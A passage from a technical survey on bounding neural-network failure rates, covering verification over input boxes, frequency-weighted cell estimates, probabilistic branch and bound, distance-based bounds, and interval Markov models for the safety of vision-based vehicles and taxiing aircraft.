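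The experiments show that much remains to be done. The generators had 100 latent numbers, and the largest boxes extended 0.1 to either side of the centre in each, so even these boxes each contain at most about 10⁻¹¹⁰ of the probability. For handwritten digits, the constant was between 11 and 18 for boxes extending 0.00001, but 115 for those extending 0.001 or 0.1, because the bounds from interval propagation then included every possible image. For a large CIFAR-10 network, the constant reached 8 × 10¹⁴.

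The sketched search stops when the probabilities from step 4 add up to 1 − ε. If the boxes do not overlap, this sum cannexceed the probability of the most probable box, so that box would have to contain nearly all the codes. Mangal and colleagues themselves call this condition overly strong.

PROLIP also needs a generator that produces each kind of image as often as it occurs in use, whereas the method of Wu and colleagues takes these frequencies from the test images. PROLIP aims to prove stability rather than correctness.

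Makers who trusted such a generator could bound the failure rate more directly. They could divide the latent space into boxes, try to verify that the classifier never gives the bad output in each box, and add up the probability of the boxes where verification fails. This is realistic only with few latent numbers. Another competition benchmark uses five inputs to generate camera images of a vehicle at a given distance. Each of its 21 problems covers a small range of inputs, and the best verifiers solved them all, finding proofs for 9 and counterexamples for 12.

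### Text

A language classifier converts words or sentences into embeddings, lists of numbers that tend to be close together for similar meanings. A verifier can check a ball in this space, but most points in the ball correspond to no sentence. A proof for a ball around "Are you a robot?" is correct but useless if the ball contains no other sentence, and a ball large enough to contain many rewordings may also contain "Do you like robots?", which needs a different answer.

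*NLP Verification* (2024) reports a trade-off in experiments between how easily balls can be verified and how well they generalise to new sentences with the same meaning. Boxes and other shapes drawn around a sentence and its rewordings did better on both measures.

The competition's safeNLP benchmark uses such boxes. One of its datasets contains questions about whether a chatbot is human, and the other contains medical queries. The benchmark's designers alter each sentence by changing characters and words and by having a language model reword it. They then find the smallest box that contains the resulting 30-dimensional embeddings. According to Kaulen and colleagues, α,β-CROWN solved all 1,080 problems, proving 433 and finding counterexamples to 647.

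A flagged share of 60% may greatly overstate the failure rate on real sentences. A box in 30 dimensions has about a billion corners, and a counterexample near one of them may not match any sentence a person could write. The 433 proofs cover a new sentence only if its embedding falls inside the box.

Other methods avoid these empty points by listing the permitted sentences. *S-GBT* (2026) and *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) allow each word to change to one of its nearest neighbours in embedding space, and aim to certify that no combination of changes alters the output. With eight alternatives per word, a 20-word sentence has 9²⁰, or about 10¹⁹, versions. The guarantee does not cover added words, changes of order or most typing errors. Near neighbours can also differ in meaning, as "hot" and "cold" do.

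*CluCERT* (2025) applies randomized smoothing to language models by randomly replacing words with similar ones. The certificate applies to the majority vote over the altered sentences, so it does not cover a model that classifies the original sentence only once.

The makers of a chatbot filter need real messages to fall in the sets around their test sentences to bound a failure rate with any of these sets. With safeNLP's boxes, they can check this directly by embedding a sample of real messages and measuring the share that lies outside every box. This share estimates a lower limit on η. η can be larger because a message inside a box still needs a partner with the same correct label, and the test sentences must occur in the right proportions.

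## Tighter bounds from frequencies and average distances

The worst-case count includes a test image if its ball contains even one bad input, and it assumes every image can move by the full distance ξ. Engineers can often get a lower figure if they also know how often each kind of input occurs, or how far images move on average. But this knowledge is an additional assumption, and some of the methods that use it produce estimates instead of bounds.

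### Adding up cells by frequency

Zhao and colleagues divide the input space into small cells. The failure rate is then a weighted sum:

true rate = sum over all cells of (probability of the cell) × (failure rate within the cell).

Suppose each input is a single number between 0 and 1, and there are four cells:

| Cell | Share of operational inputs | Failure rate within the cell | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
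| 0 to 0.25 | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 30% | 0.1% | 0.03% |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 20% | 1% | 0.20% |
| 0.75 to 1 | 10% | 5% | 0.50% |

The products add up to a failure rate of 0.73%. A worst-case count over the same cells would give 60%, because the three cells that contain at least one failure hold 60% of the inputs.

In practice engineers have to estimate both columns. Zhao and colleagues do so in five steps:

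1. Make the cells narrower than the smallest distance between data points with different labels, so that each cell should have only one correct class.
2. Estimate how densely operational inputs fall around each cell by placing a smooth bump on every data point and adding up the bumps. Statisticians call this kernel density estimation, and it needs no labels.
3. Give each cell the label of the data points in it. If the cell is empty, classify random inputs from it and use the most common output as the label. If it contains points with different labels, count the whole cell as failing.
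4. In each remaining cell, classify random inputs and record the share that the classifier gets wrong.
5. Add up the products, combine the uncertainties of all the estimates, and calculate an upper limit from a normal distribution.

They tested the method on three artificial datasets with two numbers per input, one of them from a challenge set by the company Siemens Mobility. They also applied a simplified version to two image datasets:

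| Dataset | Test error | Average over cells, unweighted | Weighted by frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens challenge | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| Artificial, sparse data | 8.00% | 0.80% | 0.83% |
| Artificial, dense data | 0.79% | 0.47% | 0.52% |
| MNIST | 2.35% | 10.66% | 3.65% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.53% | 23.81% | 23.44% |

Weighting raises the figure for the Siemens data because the classifier makes most of its errors near the middle of the square, where inputs are also most common.

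The estimates for the artificial datasets are surprisingly low. If the test points follow the operational distribution, the test error equals the true failure rate on average, yet for the sparse data the cell estimate is only about a tenth of the test error. Zhao and colleagues attribute the low cell averages to the robustness of these networks. The labels of the empty cells may be another cause. If the classifier gets every input in an empty cell wrong, the vote gives the cell the wrong label and the method records no failures there, so the estimate may be too low where data are missing. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption about voting is strong where a classifier performs very badly.

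The published upper limits also look too low. For the Siemens data, the mean is 0.4891%, the variance is 0.000004 and the 97.5% limit is 0.4899%. The paper's formula adds 1.96 standard deviations to the mean, which would give a limit of about 0.88%. The published figure instead matches adding 1.96 times the variance. Either the variance column contains standard deviations, or the limits are wrong.

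Even with the right formula, the limit assumes that the errors in all the estimates are independent, but the frequencies of neighbouring cells are estimated from the same data points. In the Siemens example, each bump has a standard deviation of 0.2, or 50 cell widths, so one unrepresentative data point shifts the estimates for thousands of cells in the same direction.

### Cells in high dimensions

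The method cannot cover whole images in this way, because dividing each pixel's range into ten parts would create 10^784 cells for a 784-pixel image, nearly all without data. Zhao and colleagues therefore use a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a short list of numbers and can turn such a list back into an image. They estimate frequencies in this compressed space, which has 8 dimensions for MNIST and 16 for CIFAR-10, but still measure failures in balls in pixel space around images from each cell.

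They checked only the most frequent cells, 170,000 for MNIST and 23,000 for CIFAR-10. At the reported times per cell, checking them one after another would take about 20 hours for MNIST and 43 hours for CIFAR-10. They suggest continuing until the checked cells hold, for example, 99% of the probability, then counting the rest as failing, which would add one percentage point. They give no upper limits for the image datasets because the program they used to measure failures did not report its uncertainty.

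In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) reduce the work by sampling k data points at random. They estimate the failure rate in a ball around each point and average these rates, weighting each by the estimated frequency of its point.

This appears to count frequency twice. Suppose two equally large regions of the compressed space hold 90% and 10% of the operational inputs. If the data follow the same distribution, a random sample already contains about nine times as many points from the first region. Giving each of those points nine times the weight reduces the second region's share of the average from 10% to 1/82, or 1.2%, so failures in rare situations barely affect the result. A plain average would be correct here, and the weights would be right only if the data points were spread evenly over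 the compressed space.

For an ordinary MNIST network, Dong and colleagues found that the weighted estimate was much lower than the plain average. Double counting would produce this gap if the common images are also the easy ones. The upper limit was fairly loose because a few points had most of the weight. Training the networks against attacks reduced both averages, but for CIFAR-10 it raised the ordinary test error from 8.5% to 16.3%.

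Zhao and colleagues also mention a simpler version, which averages the failure rates in balls around all test inputs. If the test data follow P, this amounts to measuring the error rate on slightly noisy test inputs. It avoids estimating densities, but it doesn't account for any difference between P and Q beyond the noise.

### Splitting the input space when the distribution is known

If engineers know the operational distribution exactly, they can bound the failure rate without any test data. Bernard, Cohen and colleagues (2021), in *RECURSIVE ESTIMATION OF A FAILURE PROBABILITY FOR A LIPSCHITZ FUNCTION*, consider a function g that signals a failure whenever it exceeds a threshold T. For a classifier, g could be the score of the bad output minus the highest other score, with T = 0. Their algorithm starts with a cube containing all possible inputs and works as follows:

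1. Evaluate g at the centre of the cube. If the side length is s and g has Lipschitz constant L in the maximum norm, g differs from this value by at most Ls/2 anywhere in the cube.
2. If the value at the centre exceeds T + Ls/2, every input in the cube is a failure. If it is below T − Ls/2, none is.
3. Otherwise, halve the cube along every dimension and repeat the test on each part.

The total probability of the failing cubes is a lower bound on the failure rate. Adding the probability of the undecided cubes gives an upper bound.

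In the paper's example, inputs between 0 and 1 follow a truncated normal distribution, L is about 1.61 and the true failure rate is 0.208%. After four rounds of splitting, only the interval from 0.75 to 0.8125 is undecided, and every input above it fails. The failure rate is therefore between 0.13% and 0.35%. (The paper prints 0.25% for the upper bound, but its reported gap of 0.22 percentage points requires 0.35%.) These bounds take only eight evaluations of g. Eight random tests without a failure would exclude only rates above 31%, at 95% confidence.

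The advantage over random testing disappears as the number of inputs grows. With d ≥ 2 inputs and n evaluations, the gap between the bounds is at most a constant times n^(−1/(d−1)) if the input density is bounded and g is not too flat near the threshold. Halving the gap takes about 2^(d−1) times as many evaluations, which is 4 times for three inputs and 512 times for ten. Random testing needs about four times as many however many inputs there are. Bernard and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on their rate under the same assumptions.

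The algorithm also needs the probability of each cube. If there is no formula for it, engineers can estimate it by simulating inputs, without evaluating g again. The bounds then hold only with a chosen confidence, and only approximately for a finite number of simulated inputs.

### Probabilistic branch and bound

For neural networks, a verifier can replace the Lipschitz test. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2025) uses linear relaxation to bound the network's outputs over a box of inputs. Its algorithm always works on the most probable undecided boxes, because settling those narrows the bounds most. It can also choose which input to split by estimating which split would help most.

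They tested it on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that help crewless aircraft avoid collisions. Each network has five inputs. For three of them, the table gives the proven range of the share of inputs that violate a safety rule:

| Network | After 10 seconds | After 1 minute | After 1 hour | Exact share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,3 | 0.17% to 2.92% | 0.61% to 2.26% | 1.12% to 1.75% | 1.43% |
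| 4,9 | 0% to 3.31% | 0% to 1.55% | 0.08% to 0.29% | 0.15% |
| 5,8 | 0.90% to 4.13% | 1.55% to 3.10% | 1.97% to 2.57% | 2.20% |

Another program, running on different hardware, had taken 4.5 to 12.5 hours to compute each exact share. These results assume that all inputs are equally likely, so they are not failure rates for real flights.

The number of inputs again limits which problems the algorithm can solve. In a test with census data, it solved problems with up to seven variables in under 30 minutes but could not finish one with eight in an hour. Network size had little effect on running time, although the larger networks in this test may not have had more complicated decision boundaries. Boetius and colleagues do not account for rounding errors.

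Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, try to find better places to split the input space. They sample inputs and keep mainly those whose outputs are close to violating the safety rule. They then fit a regression tree, which uses a sequence of yes-or-no splits to separate safe samples from unsafe ones. A verifier checks each resulting box, so an unrepresentative sample can make the bounds looser but not wrong.

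For nine ACAS Xu networks with normally distributed inputs, Li and colleagues' upper bounds on the failure rate ranged from 1.5% to 8.7%, compared with 4.6% to 12.1% for an earlier method, ProbStar. A simple branch-and-bound program that always halves the longest side of a box ran out of time on all nine. Li and colleagues did not test the more selective splitting rules of Boetius and colleagues, so the comparison doesn't show which of the two newer methods is better. On a rocket-landing controller with nine inputs, the gap between Li and colleagues' lower and upper bounds ranged from 8 to 65 percentage points.

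These methods are therefore unsuitable for an obstacle detector that takes 10,000 pixels as input. They could work if the makers described each scene with a few numbers, such as the car's position and the brightness, and verified the renderer and the detector together.

The bounds also depend on the assumed distribution. Boetius and colleagues fitted theirs to the census data, so their proofs apply to the fitted distribution and not to the population. If the assumed and true probabilities of every set of inputs differ by at most one percentage point, adding one point to the upper bound makes it valid for the population.

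### Limiting the average distance

The makers of the obstacle detector may not know the greatest distance between a camera image and its simulated partner, but they may have a limit ρ on the average distance. By Markov's inequality, the share of pairs more than ξ apart is then at most ρ/ξ. If the share were larger, those pairs alone would push the average above ρ. Using this share as η in the relaxed bound gives

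P(B) ≤ Q(B_ξ) + ρ/ξ.

With ρ = 0.03 and ξ = 0.3, the extra term is 10%. If the procedure flags 3.1% of the simulated images at this radius, the bound is 13.1% before any allowance for sample size.

This bound is higher than necessary because it assumes that a flagged image can become bad without adding to the average distance. Each image that moves into the bad region uses up part of the permitted distance. *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity* (Ho-Nguyen and Wright, 2021) calculates the exact worst case by moving test inputs into the bad region, starting with the nearest, until the average distance moved reaches ρ.

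In the earlier five-point example, the classifier gives the bad output for inputs of 0.8 or more. Suppose the average distance is at most 0.02. The total budget for five points is then 0.10:

| Test input | Distance to the bad region | Part moved | Budget used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0 | Already bad | 0 |
| 0.85 | 0 | Already bad | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.05 | All | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | One sixth | 0.05 |
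| 0.2 | 0.6 | None | 0 |

The worst-case rate is (2 + 1 + 1/6)/5 = 63.3%. Moving one sixth of a point means one sixth of the operational inputs paired with it are bad. Markov's inequality gives at best a bound of 66.7%, with ξ just below 0.3.

The same answer follows from a formula. If d_i is the distance from test input i to the bad region, then

highest P(B) = minimum over ξ > 0 of [ρ/ξ + average of max(0, 1 − d_i/ξ)].

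At ξ = 0.3, the two terms are 6.7% and 56.7%, which again add up to 63.3%. The second term is like the flagged count, but weights each input by its distance d_i to the nearest bad input. An input that is already bad counts fully, one with d_i equal to half the ball's radius counts as half, and one with d_i equal to the radius or more counts as zero. Engineers who don't know d_i can use a certified radius instead, which is never greater than d_i, so the bound stays the same or rises.

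For a new sample from Q, the bounds also need an allowance for chance. If ξ is fixed in advance, this allowance is about 3.9 percentage points for 1,000 images at 95% confidence, by Hoeffding's inequality for averages of numbers between 0 and 1.

Ho-Nguyen and Wright also state the result in terms of the test inputs closest to failure. For example, the bound is at most 5% exactly when the nearest 5% of test inputs are on average at least ρ/0.05 from the bad region, or 0.6 when ρ = 0.03. A bound of 0.5% would require an average distance of 6, which is impossible in the maximum norm because two images can differ by at most 1. With that norm and ρ = 0.03, the bound cannot fall below 3% for any detector with at least one bad input.

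An average is therefore a poor basis for bounding rare failures, and it is also hard to measure. If 500 pairs have an average distance of 0.03, one pair in a hundred might still be very far apart. By Hoeffding's inequality, the 95% upper limit on the true average is about 0.085, so by Markov's inequality up to 28% of pairs could be more than 0.3 apart. The earlier count, which found no such pair among 500, limited this share to 0.6%. Makers who have pairs are better off counting the distant ones, and the average is useful mainly when they know nothing else.

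### Adding noise to the input

Adding random noise to every input before classifying it can make a classifier less sensitive to the average distance. In *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022) prove a bound for such classifiers that requires neither a verifier nor the network's Lipschitz constant.

Suppose the noise in each pixel is normally distributed with standard deviation σ. The noisy versions of two images that are a Euclidean distance D apart then follow two overlapping distributions. The probability of any event, including a bad output, differs between them by at most

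ψ(D) = erf(D/(2√2σ)),

where erf is the error function, which rises from 0 towards 1. The curve gets flatter as D increases, so the average of ψ(D) over all pairs is at most ψ at the average distance. This gives

failure rate under P ≤ failure rate under Q + ψ(ρ),

where both rates are for the classifier with noise. For small ρ, the extra term is about 0.4ρ/σ.

Suppose the makers use σ = 0.5, and the noisy detector misses 8 of 1,000 simulated obstacles. The 95% limit on its failure rate in simulation is about 1.4%. If the average distance to the camera images is at most 0.03, the extra term is 2.4 percentage points, and the limit on its failure rate on the road is 3.8%. The makers need to classify only one noisy copy of each image, while ordinary randomized smoothing requires many.

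However, a Euclidean distance of 0.03 is tiny for an image with 10,000 pixels. Spread evenly, it changes each pixel by 0.0003, less than a tenth of one brightness level. Brightening every pixel by 0.01 produces a distance of 1 and an extra term of 68 percentage points. More noise would lower this term, but σ = 0.5 is already half the brightness range, and the detector has to recognise obstacles in the noisy images. The bound also doesn't apply to the same network without noise.

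Kumar and colleagues avoid the problem of pixel distance by randomizing a physical property of the image. For colour shifts, they multiply the red, green and blue values by random factors and measure distance by the size of the shift instead of the change in pixels. If the average shift between simulator and camera is 0.1 on this scale and the noise has σ = 0.8, the extra term is about 5 percentage points, regardless of the number of pixels. On CIFAR-10, the guaranteed accuracy of the randomized classifier was often higher than the measured accuracy of an ordinary one under shifts of the same size.

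The theorem for colour shifts assumes that each camera image is an exact recolouring of its simulated partner and has the same correct label. If even a small share of the pairs also differ in some other way, such as a shadow, the distance for those pairs is infinite by this measure, which makes the average infinite too. The makers could leave those pairs out and add their share to η.

### A guarantee for confident outputs

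The method of Blohm and colleagues, described earlier, gives an upper bound on how often the classifier is confident in an output even though a nearby input gets a different one. On a chart of confidence against distance to the nearest input with a different output, these cases lie in the corner with high confidence and short distance. The confidence threshold κ and radius ξ set the corner's boundaries.

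The guarantee relies on the sample being an epsilon-net, meaning that it contains at least one point from every such corner whose probability is at least ε, so any corner with no sampled input has probability below ε. A moderate sample is enough because corners are simple shapes. Given any three inputs, a corner that contains the one with the lowest confidence and the one with the greatest distance contains all three, so corners can separate the samples in only a limited number of ways.

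The required number of inputs grows slightly faster than 1/ε, so lowering ε from 1% to 0.1% would raise it from the earlier 6,300 to more than 63,000. Each input needs its own distance calculation.

A stable output can be wrong, so the result does not bound how often the classifier fails. It also applies only to the distribution the sample was drawn from.

The coupling argument can turn the guarantee into a bound on failures. Suppose each camera image lies within ξ of its simulated partner. If the detector outputs "no obstacle" on the camera image, there are three possibilities for the partner: it also gets "no obstacle", it gets "obstacle" with confidence of at most κ, or it gets "obstacle" with higher confidence and so lies in the worrying corner. Therefore

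P(B) ≤ Pr[Z gets "no obstacle" or has confidence of at most κ] + ε.

Suppose that none of 6,300 simulated images has both confidence above 0.9 and a different output within 0.3. Of another 1,000 simulated images, 40 get "no obstacle" or have confidence of at most 0.9. The 95% limit on the share of such images is about 5.2%, so the failure rate is at most 6.2%, with an overall confidence of at least 90%. The earlier limit of 4.2% is lower because the flagged count includes an uncertain image only if the verifier cannot clear its ball. But once the makers have an empty corner, they can apply this bound to further images by running only the detector.

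The table compares the methods in this section:

| Method | What engineers need | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cells weighted by frequency (Zhao and colleagues, Dong and colleagues) | Data with operational frequencies, and a correct label for each cell | Estimate with an approximate upper limit | Empty cells and poor density estimates in high dimensions |
| Recursive splitting (Bernard and colleagues) | Exact operational distribution and a Lipschitz constant | Certain lower and upper bounds | Practical only for a few inputs |
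| Probabilistic branch and bound (Boetius and colleagues, Li and colleagues) | Operational distribution with computable box probabilities, and a sound verifier | Certain lower and upper bounds | Slow or loose at eight or nine inputs |
| Average distance (Ho-Nguyen and Wright) | Limit on the average distance, and a certified radius for each test input | Upper bound, with an allowance for sample size | Loose for rare failures |
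| Noise on every input (Kumar and colleagues) | Limit on the average distance, and a classifier that works with noise | Upper bound for the noisy classifier only | Large extra term for ordinary pixel differences |
| Epsilon-net (Blohm and colleagues) | Independent sample with sound distances | Limit on how often confident outputs are unstable | Bounds failures only with a further assumption about P |

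## From a classifier's bound to the safety of a whole system

A missed obstacle does not always cause a crash, because the detector examines many images as the car approaches, and a later detection may still leave enough room to stop. To find out how often the car will crash, the makers have to combine the detector's miss rates with a model of how the car moves and brakes.

### Rates as intervals in a Markov model

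A Markov model describes a system as a set of states and gives the probability of moving from each state to every other one in the next step. A braking car's state could be its speed and its distance from the obstacle. In an interval Markov model, some probabilities are ranges instead of single numbers. The upper and lower counts described earlier could supply these ranges.

Suppose the car travels at 10 m/s and the detector examines one image per second, at 40 m, 30 m and 20 m from the obstacle. A detection at any of these distances stops the car in time, and three misses cause a crash. The makers have a lower and an upper limit on the miss rate at each distance:

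| Distance | Miss rate | Highest probability of a crash from here |
|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 0.1% to 2% | 2% |
| 30 m | 1% to 5% | 5% × 2% = 0.1% |
| 40 m | 4% to 10% | 10% × 0.1% = 0.01% |

A model checker is a program that calculates such probabilities. It can work backwards from the crash, as in the table, read from top to bottom. The result is at most one crash in 10,000 approaches. With the lowest miss rates, it would be one in 2.5 million.

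The highest miss rate is not always the worst. If sudden braking could make the car behind run into this one, a detection would also carry a risk. In every state,

crash probability = miss rate × (crash probability after a miss) + (1 − miss rate) × (crash probability after a detection).

This value changes linearly with the miss rate, so its maximum is at one end of the interval. The model checker only has to compare the two ends.

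Realistic models also contain choices that have no probabilities. If one state covers all distances from 30 to 35 m, for example, the next state may depend on where in that range the car is. The model checker then computes its result for the most dangerous possibility. A model with both intervals and choices is an interval Markov decision process, and model checkers such as PRISM and Storm can analyse it.

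### Misses that persist from one image to the next

Multiplying the three miss rates is correct only if a miss at one distance does not make a miss at the next more likely. Suppose 2% of approaches happen in thick fog, and the detector misses every obstacle in it. Its miss rates could still be 2%, 5% and 10% at the three distances, as the table allows. But the car would crash on at least 2% of approaches, 200 times the calculated maximum.

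If the makers don't know how the misses depend on each other, the best upper limit they can put on the probability of three misses is the smallest of the three rates, 2%. If a single miss were enough to cause a crash, they would have to add the rates, which gives 17%.

Such dependence is likely in practice. *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (2020) expects errors in estimated distance to be positively correlated at neighbouring times. Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that losing track of an object for a long time may matter more than the average error. They simulate missed detections with a two-state Markov chain ("detected" and "missed"), varying the share of time spent in each state and how long each lasts. If a detector misses 2% of images, and each miss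 has a 90% chance of being followed by another, the probability of missing three given consecutive images is 2% × 0.9 × 0.9 = 1.6%, compared with 0.0008% if misses were independent.

One remedy is to include the cause of the errors in the model. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, do this for TaxiNet, a network in an experimental Boeing system that keeps aircraft on the centreline of a taxiway. TaxiNet estimates the aircraft's heading correctly in 91.25% of bright images but only 53.87% of dark ones. Watson and colleagues built a separate model for each kind of lighting and calculated the worst probability of straying too far from the centreline within two periods of 20 steps. The aircraft starts centred and straight with a probability of at least 90%:

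| Lighting | Worst probability of straying |
|---|---|
| Bright in both periods | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark in both periods | 55.1% |
| Drawn at random at every step | 30.7% |

The model behind the last row pools all the images, as if the lighting could change at every step. Its figure is far too low for an aircraft that stays in the dark.

*The missing link* (2021), on safety arguments for automated driving, uses a formula to relate error rates for single images to the probability of a dangerous sequence. For example, repeated errors in locating an oncoming car can produce a wrong estimate of its speed, and the automated car may then turn left in front of it. The formula can differ between conditions, because rain may cause several such errors in a row.

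### Rates taken directly from test results

The simplest way to fill in a Markov model is to treat the observed rates as exact. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues did this for an earlier TaxiNet model in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023). They took the rates from a confusion matrix, a table that counts how often each true class received each output. TaxiNet correctly classified 4,748 of the 7,035 images in which the aircraft was heading roughly straight, so the Markov model uses 67.5% as the probability of a correct output in that case.

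They explicitly assume that the distribution of images does not change over time and that the 11,108 test images are independent draws from it. In the terms used here, P and Q are the same. The observed rates also contain sampling error. TaxiNet never mistook a left heading for a right one in 2,101 images, so the model gives this error a probability of zero, but by the rule of three the true probability could be as high as 0.14%.

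Păsăreanu and colleagues also calculated confidence intervals for the probability of an accident, leaving out transitions that never occurred in the data. They could do this for at most four steps within a two-hour time limit, whereas PRISM could analyse 30 steps with exact rates in under 0.1 seconds.

Persistent errors are a problem for their model too. In one version, a check rejects 17.9% of images, and the system takes a new image after each rejection. If rejections are independent, the probability of ten in a row is about three in 100 million, but a dirty lens could make such a run far more likely.

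### Allowing for sampling error and variation within a state

Cleaveland and colleagues replace the observed rate in each range of distances, or bin, with a Clopper-Pearson interval. They divide the permitted error probability by the number of bins because all the intervals must hold at the same time. With 20 bins and an overall confidence of 95%, each interval needs a confidence of 99.75%.

Such an interval covers only the average detection probability in its bin. In their synthetic test, the detector finds the obstacle 62% of the time at 30 m and 50% of the time at 35 m. The average over this bin is about 56%, which is too optimistic for a car at 35 m. They therefore fit a logistic regression, an S-shaped curve, to all the data and widen each interval on both sides by the amount the curve rises or falls within the bin. Here, a confidence interval of 53% to 59% would widen by 12 percentage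 points on each side to 41% to 71%, which includes the probabilities at both ends of the bin.

Narrow bins need little widening but contain few images, so their confidence intervals are wide. Wide bins have the opposite problem.

Cleaveland and colleagues prove that the resulting model gives valid limits on the probability of a crash, with the chosen confidence, if the curve varies within each bin at least as much as the true detection probability does. This condition may fail if the detector has a narrow blind spot that the smooth curve misses. They report that the condition largely held in their experiments and leave studying it theoretically to future work. The detection probability in their model also depends only on the car's current state, so that state would have to include persistent fog.

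They tested the method on a car that approaches a stationary obstacle at 20 m/s from 50 m away. It brakes lightly or fully depending on its speed and distance, but only while the detector reports the obstacle. One detector was synthetic, with known detection probabilities, and the other was YOLO11 in the CARLA simulator. With YOLO11, the car crashed in 330 of 500 runs, so the probability of a crash was between 62% and 70% at 95% confidence. The table shows when each method's range for the probability of safety contained the value observed in such runs:

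| Method | Synthetic detector | YOLO11 |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence intervals with widening | At every bin width | At every bin width |
| Confidence intervals without widening | Only for very narrow bins | Only for narrow bins |
| Observed rates without confidence intervals | Similar, with narrower ranges | Never |
| Confidence intervals from the fitted curve alone | Nearly the same result as with the true rates | Not for narrow bins |

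The fitted curve did well on the synthetic detector because that detector's probabilities follow exactly such a curve. YOLO11's do not.

The full method's ranges were quite wide for large bins, and in the synthetic test 70% of the widening would have been enough. But the confidence intervals for YOLO11 may be too narrow, because the 181,000 images came from only 500 simulated drives, and images from the same drive are probably not independent.

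### Checking the intervals in a new environment

Intervals from one environment may not hold in another. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, add a test for this. They build an interval model from data in the original environment and use PRISM to find the lowest probability that the system completes its task safely. They then collect data in the new environment and, for each state, do the following:

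1. Start with a prior belief that treats all possible sets of output probabilities as equally likely.
2. Update this belief with the outputs observed in the new environment.
3. Draw many sets of probabilities from the updated belief and record the share that lies within the original intervals.

This share is the confidence that the intervals for that state still hold. The overall figure is the median over all states.

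One experiment simulated an agent that has to reach a target using noisy estimates of the target's position. The model guaranteed a success rate of at least 58%. In four data sets from the original environment, the agent always succeeded, and the median confidence was between 65% and 78%. In ten environments with a large constant error in the estimates, the success rate fell to between 2.5% and 50.5%, and the confidence was always zero. The confidence separated the two groups perfectly, but Peper and colleagues left out environments with smaller errors because they could not clearly tell whether the model covered them.

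The median can hide a dangerous change. If the detector gets worse only within 20 m of an obstacle, and those states are fewer than half of the total, the median may hardly move. Peper and colleagues chose the median because states with little data would make the lowest confidence uninformative. But the safety guarantee requires the intervals for all states to hold at the same time. If 20 states each had a confidence of 78% and the beliefs about them were independent, the confidence that all 20 intervals hold would be 0.7%.

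The guaranteed safety can also depend heavily on how finely the model divides the space. In a small comparison, it rose from 3.6% with squares of side 1 to 99.98% with squares of side 0.5. A second experiment, using camera images of a car that has to climb a hill, gave a guarantee of 99.91%, but this was for starting points such as one with the car already near the top and moving at full speed.

### Using worst-case counts instead

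Both Cleaveland and colleagues and Peper and colleagues compute their intervals from the outputs on the test images themselves, not from the worst outputs in a ball around each image. Their intervals therefore do not allow for a camera image that differs from its simulated partner. Intervals from worst-case counts would allow for this difference, but the makers would need more than the single limit of 4.4% to compute them.

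Each state would need a separate count. If images taken at 20 m make up 5% of the total, the detector could miss 88% of them and still have an overall miss rate of 4.4%. With 20 states and 1,000 images for each, a verifier would have to check 20,000 balls. At the competition's 3.6 minutes per ball, this would take 1,200 hours.

The camera images at every distance within a state must also have close partners among that state's test images. If they do, the count already covers variation within the state, and no further widening is necessary. But the states would have to be very narrow, because a pixel that can change by 4 per metre, as in the earlier example, can turn from black to white over a movement of 0.25 m.

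The lower ends of the intervals may cause a technical problem, because Cleaveland and colleagues require every possible transition to have a probability above zero. The algorithms they use need a fixed set of transitions. The lower count is often zero, since few balls provably get the bad output throughout. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes a similar effect in models built with Lipschitz constants, whose conservative estimates can include transitions that never appear in the data. The makers would need a model checker that accepts intervals starting at zero.

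Errors that persist from one image to the next remain the hardest problem. Multiplying the upper limits is valid if the next camera image comes from a distribution within ξ of the test distribution for that state, whatever the detector has output so far. Fog violates this condition, because after two misses in fog the next image is probably foggy too.

In the three-step example, the makers could avoid multiplication by counting whole approaches. They simulate 1,000 independent approaches and count those in which the procedure flags all three images. If 5 do, the 95% upper limit on the crash probability is about 1.05%. This requires a coupling that pairs each real approach with a simulated one so that all three pairs of images are within ξ. Then, whenever the detector misses all three real images, the procedure flags all three simulated ones. A foggy real approach has to be paired with a foggy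 simulated one, but the misses within an approach do not have to be independent. The method works here because the car keeps the same speed until the first detection, so the images before a crash do not depend on the detector's outputs.

### The bound in a safety argument

A regulator or a company's own safety board may ask for a safety case before approving a system. A safety case is a written argument that supports a main claim with smaller claims and evidence. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Banks and colleagues, 2020) proposes one for neural networks. The main claim of that safety case is a limit on the probability of failure per demand, where a demand is an occasion when the system has to act.

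One example uses verified balls around inputs on a line. If operational inputs are spread evenly along the line, the failure rate is at most ε, the share of the line outside the balls. Confidence in this bound, θ, is below 100% because the verifier may have a bug or the correct label may change within a ball. The method doesn't carry over directly to images, because balls around test images cover almost none of the input space. A worst-case count could replace this coverage figure, with θ also accounting for doubts about the coupling.

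θ is a degree of belief, whereas the 95% confidence of a Clopper-Pearson limit describes how often the method gives a valid limit. The makers therefore have to judge how strongly they believe the bound. Suppose they are 90% sure that the miss rate is at most 4.2%. They can then update this belief with real tests, using conservative Bayesian inference. Ordinary Bayesian inference needs a complete prior distribution for the miss rate. The conservative version considers every prior that agrees with the stated belief and uses the one that gives the least favourable result.

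If the target is a miss rate of at most p, with p above ε, the least favourable prior puts probability θ on a rate of exactly ε and the rest just above p. After n independent real images without a miss, the confidence that the detector meets the target is at least

θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n].

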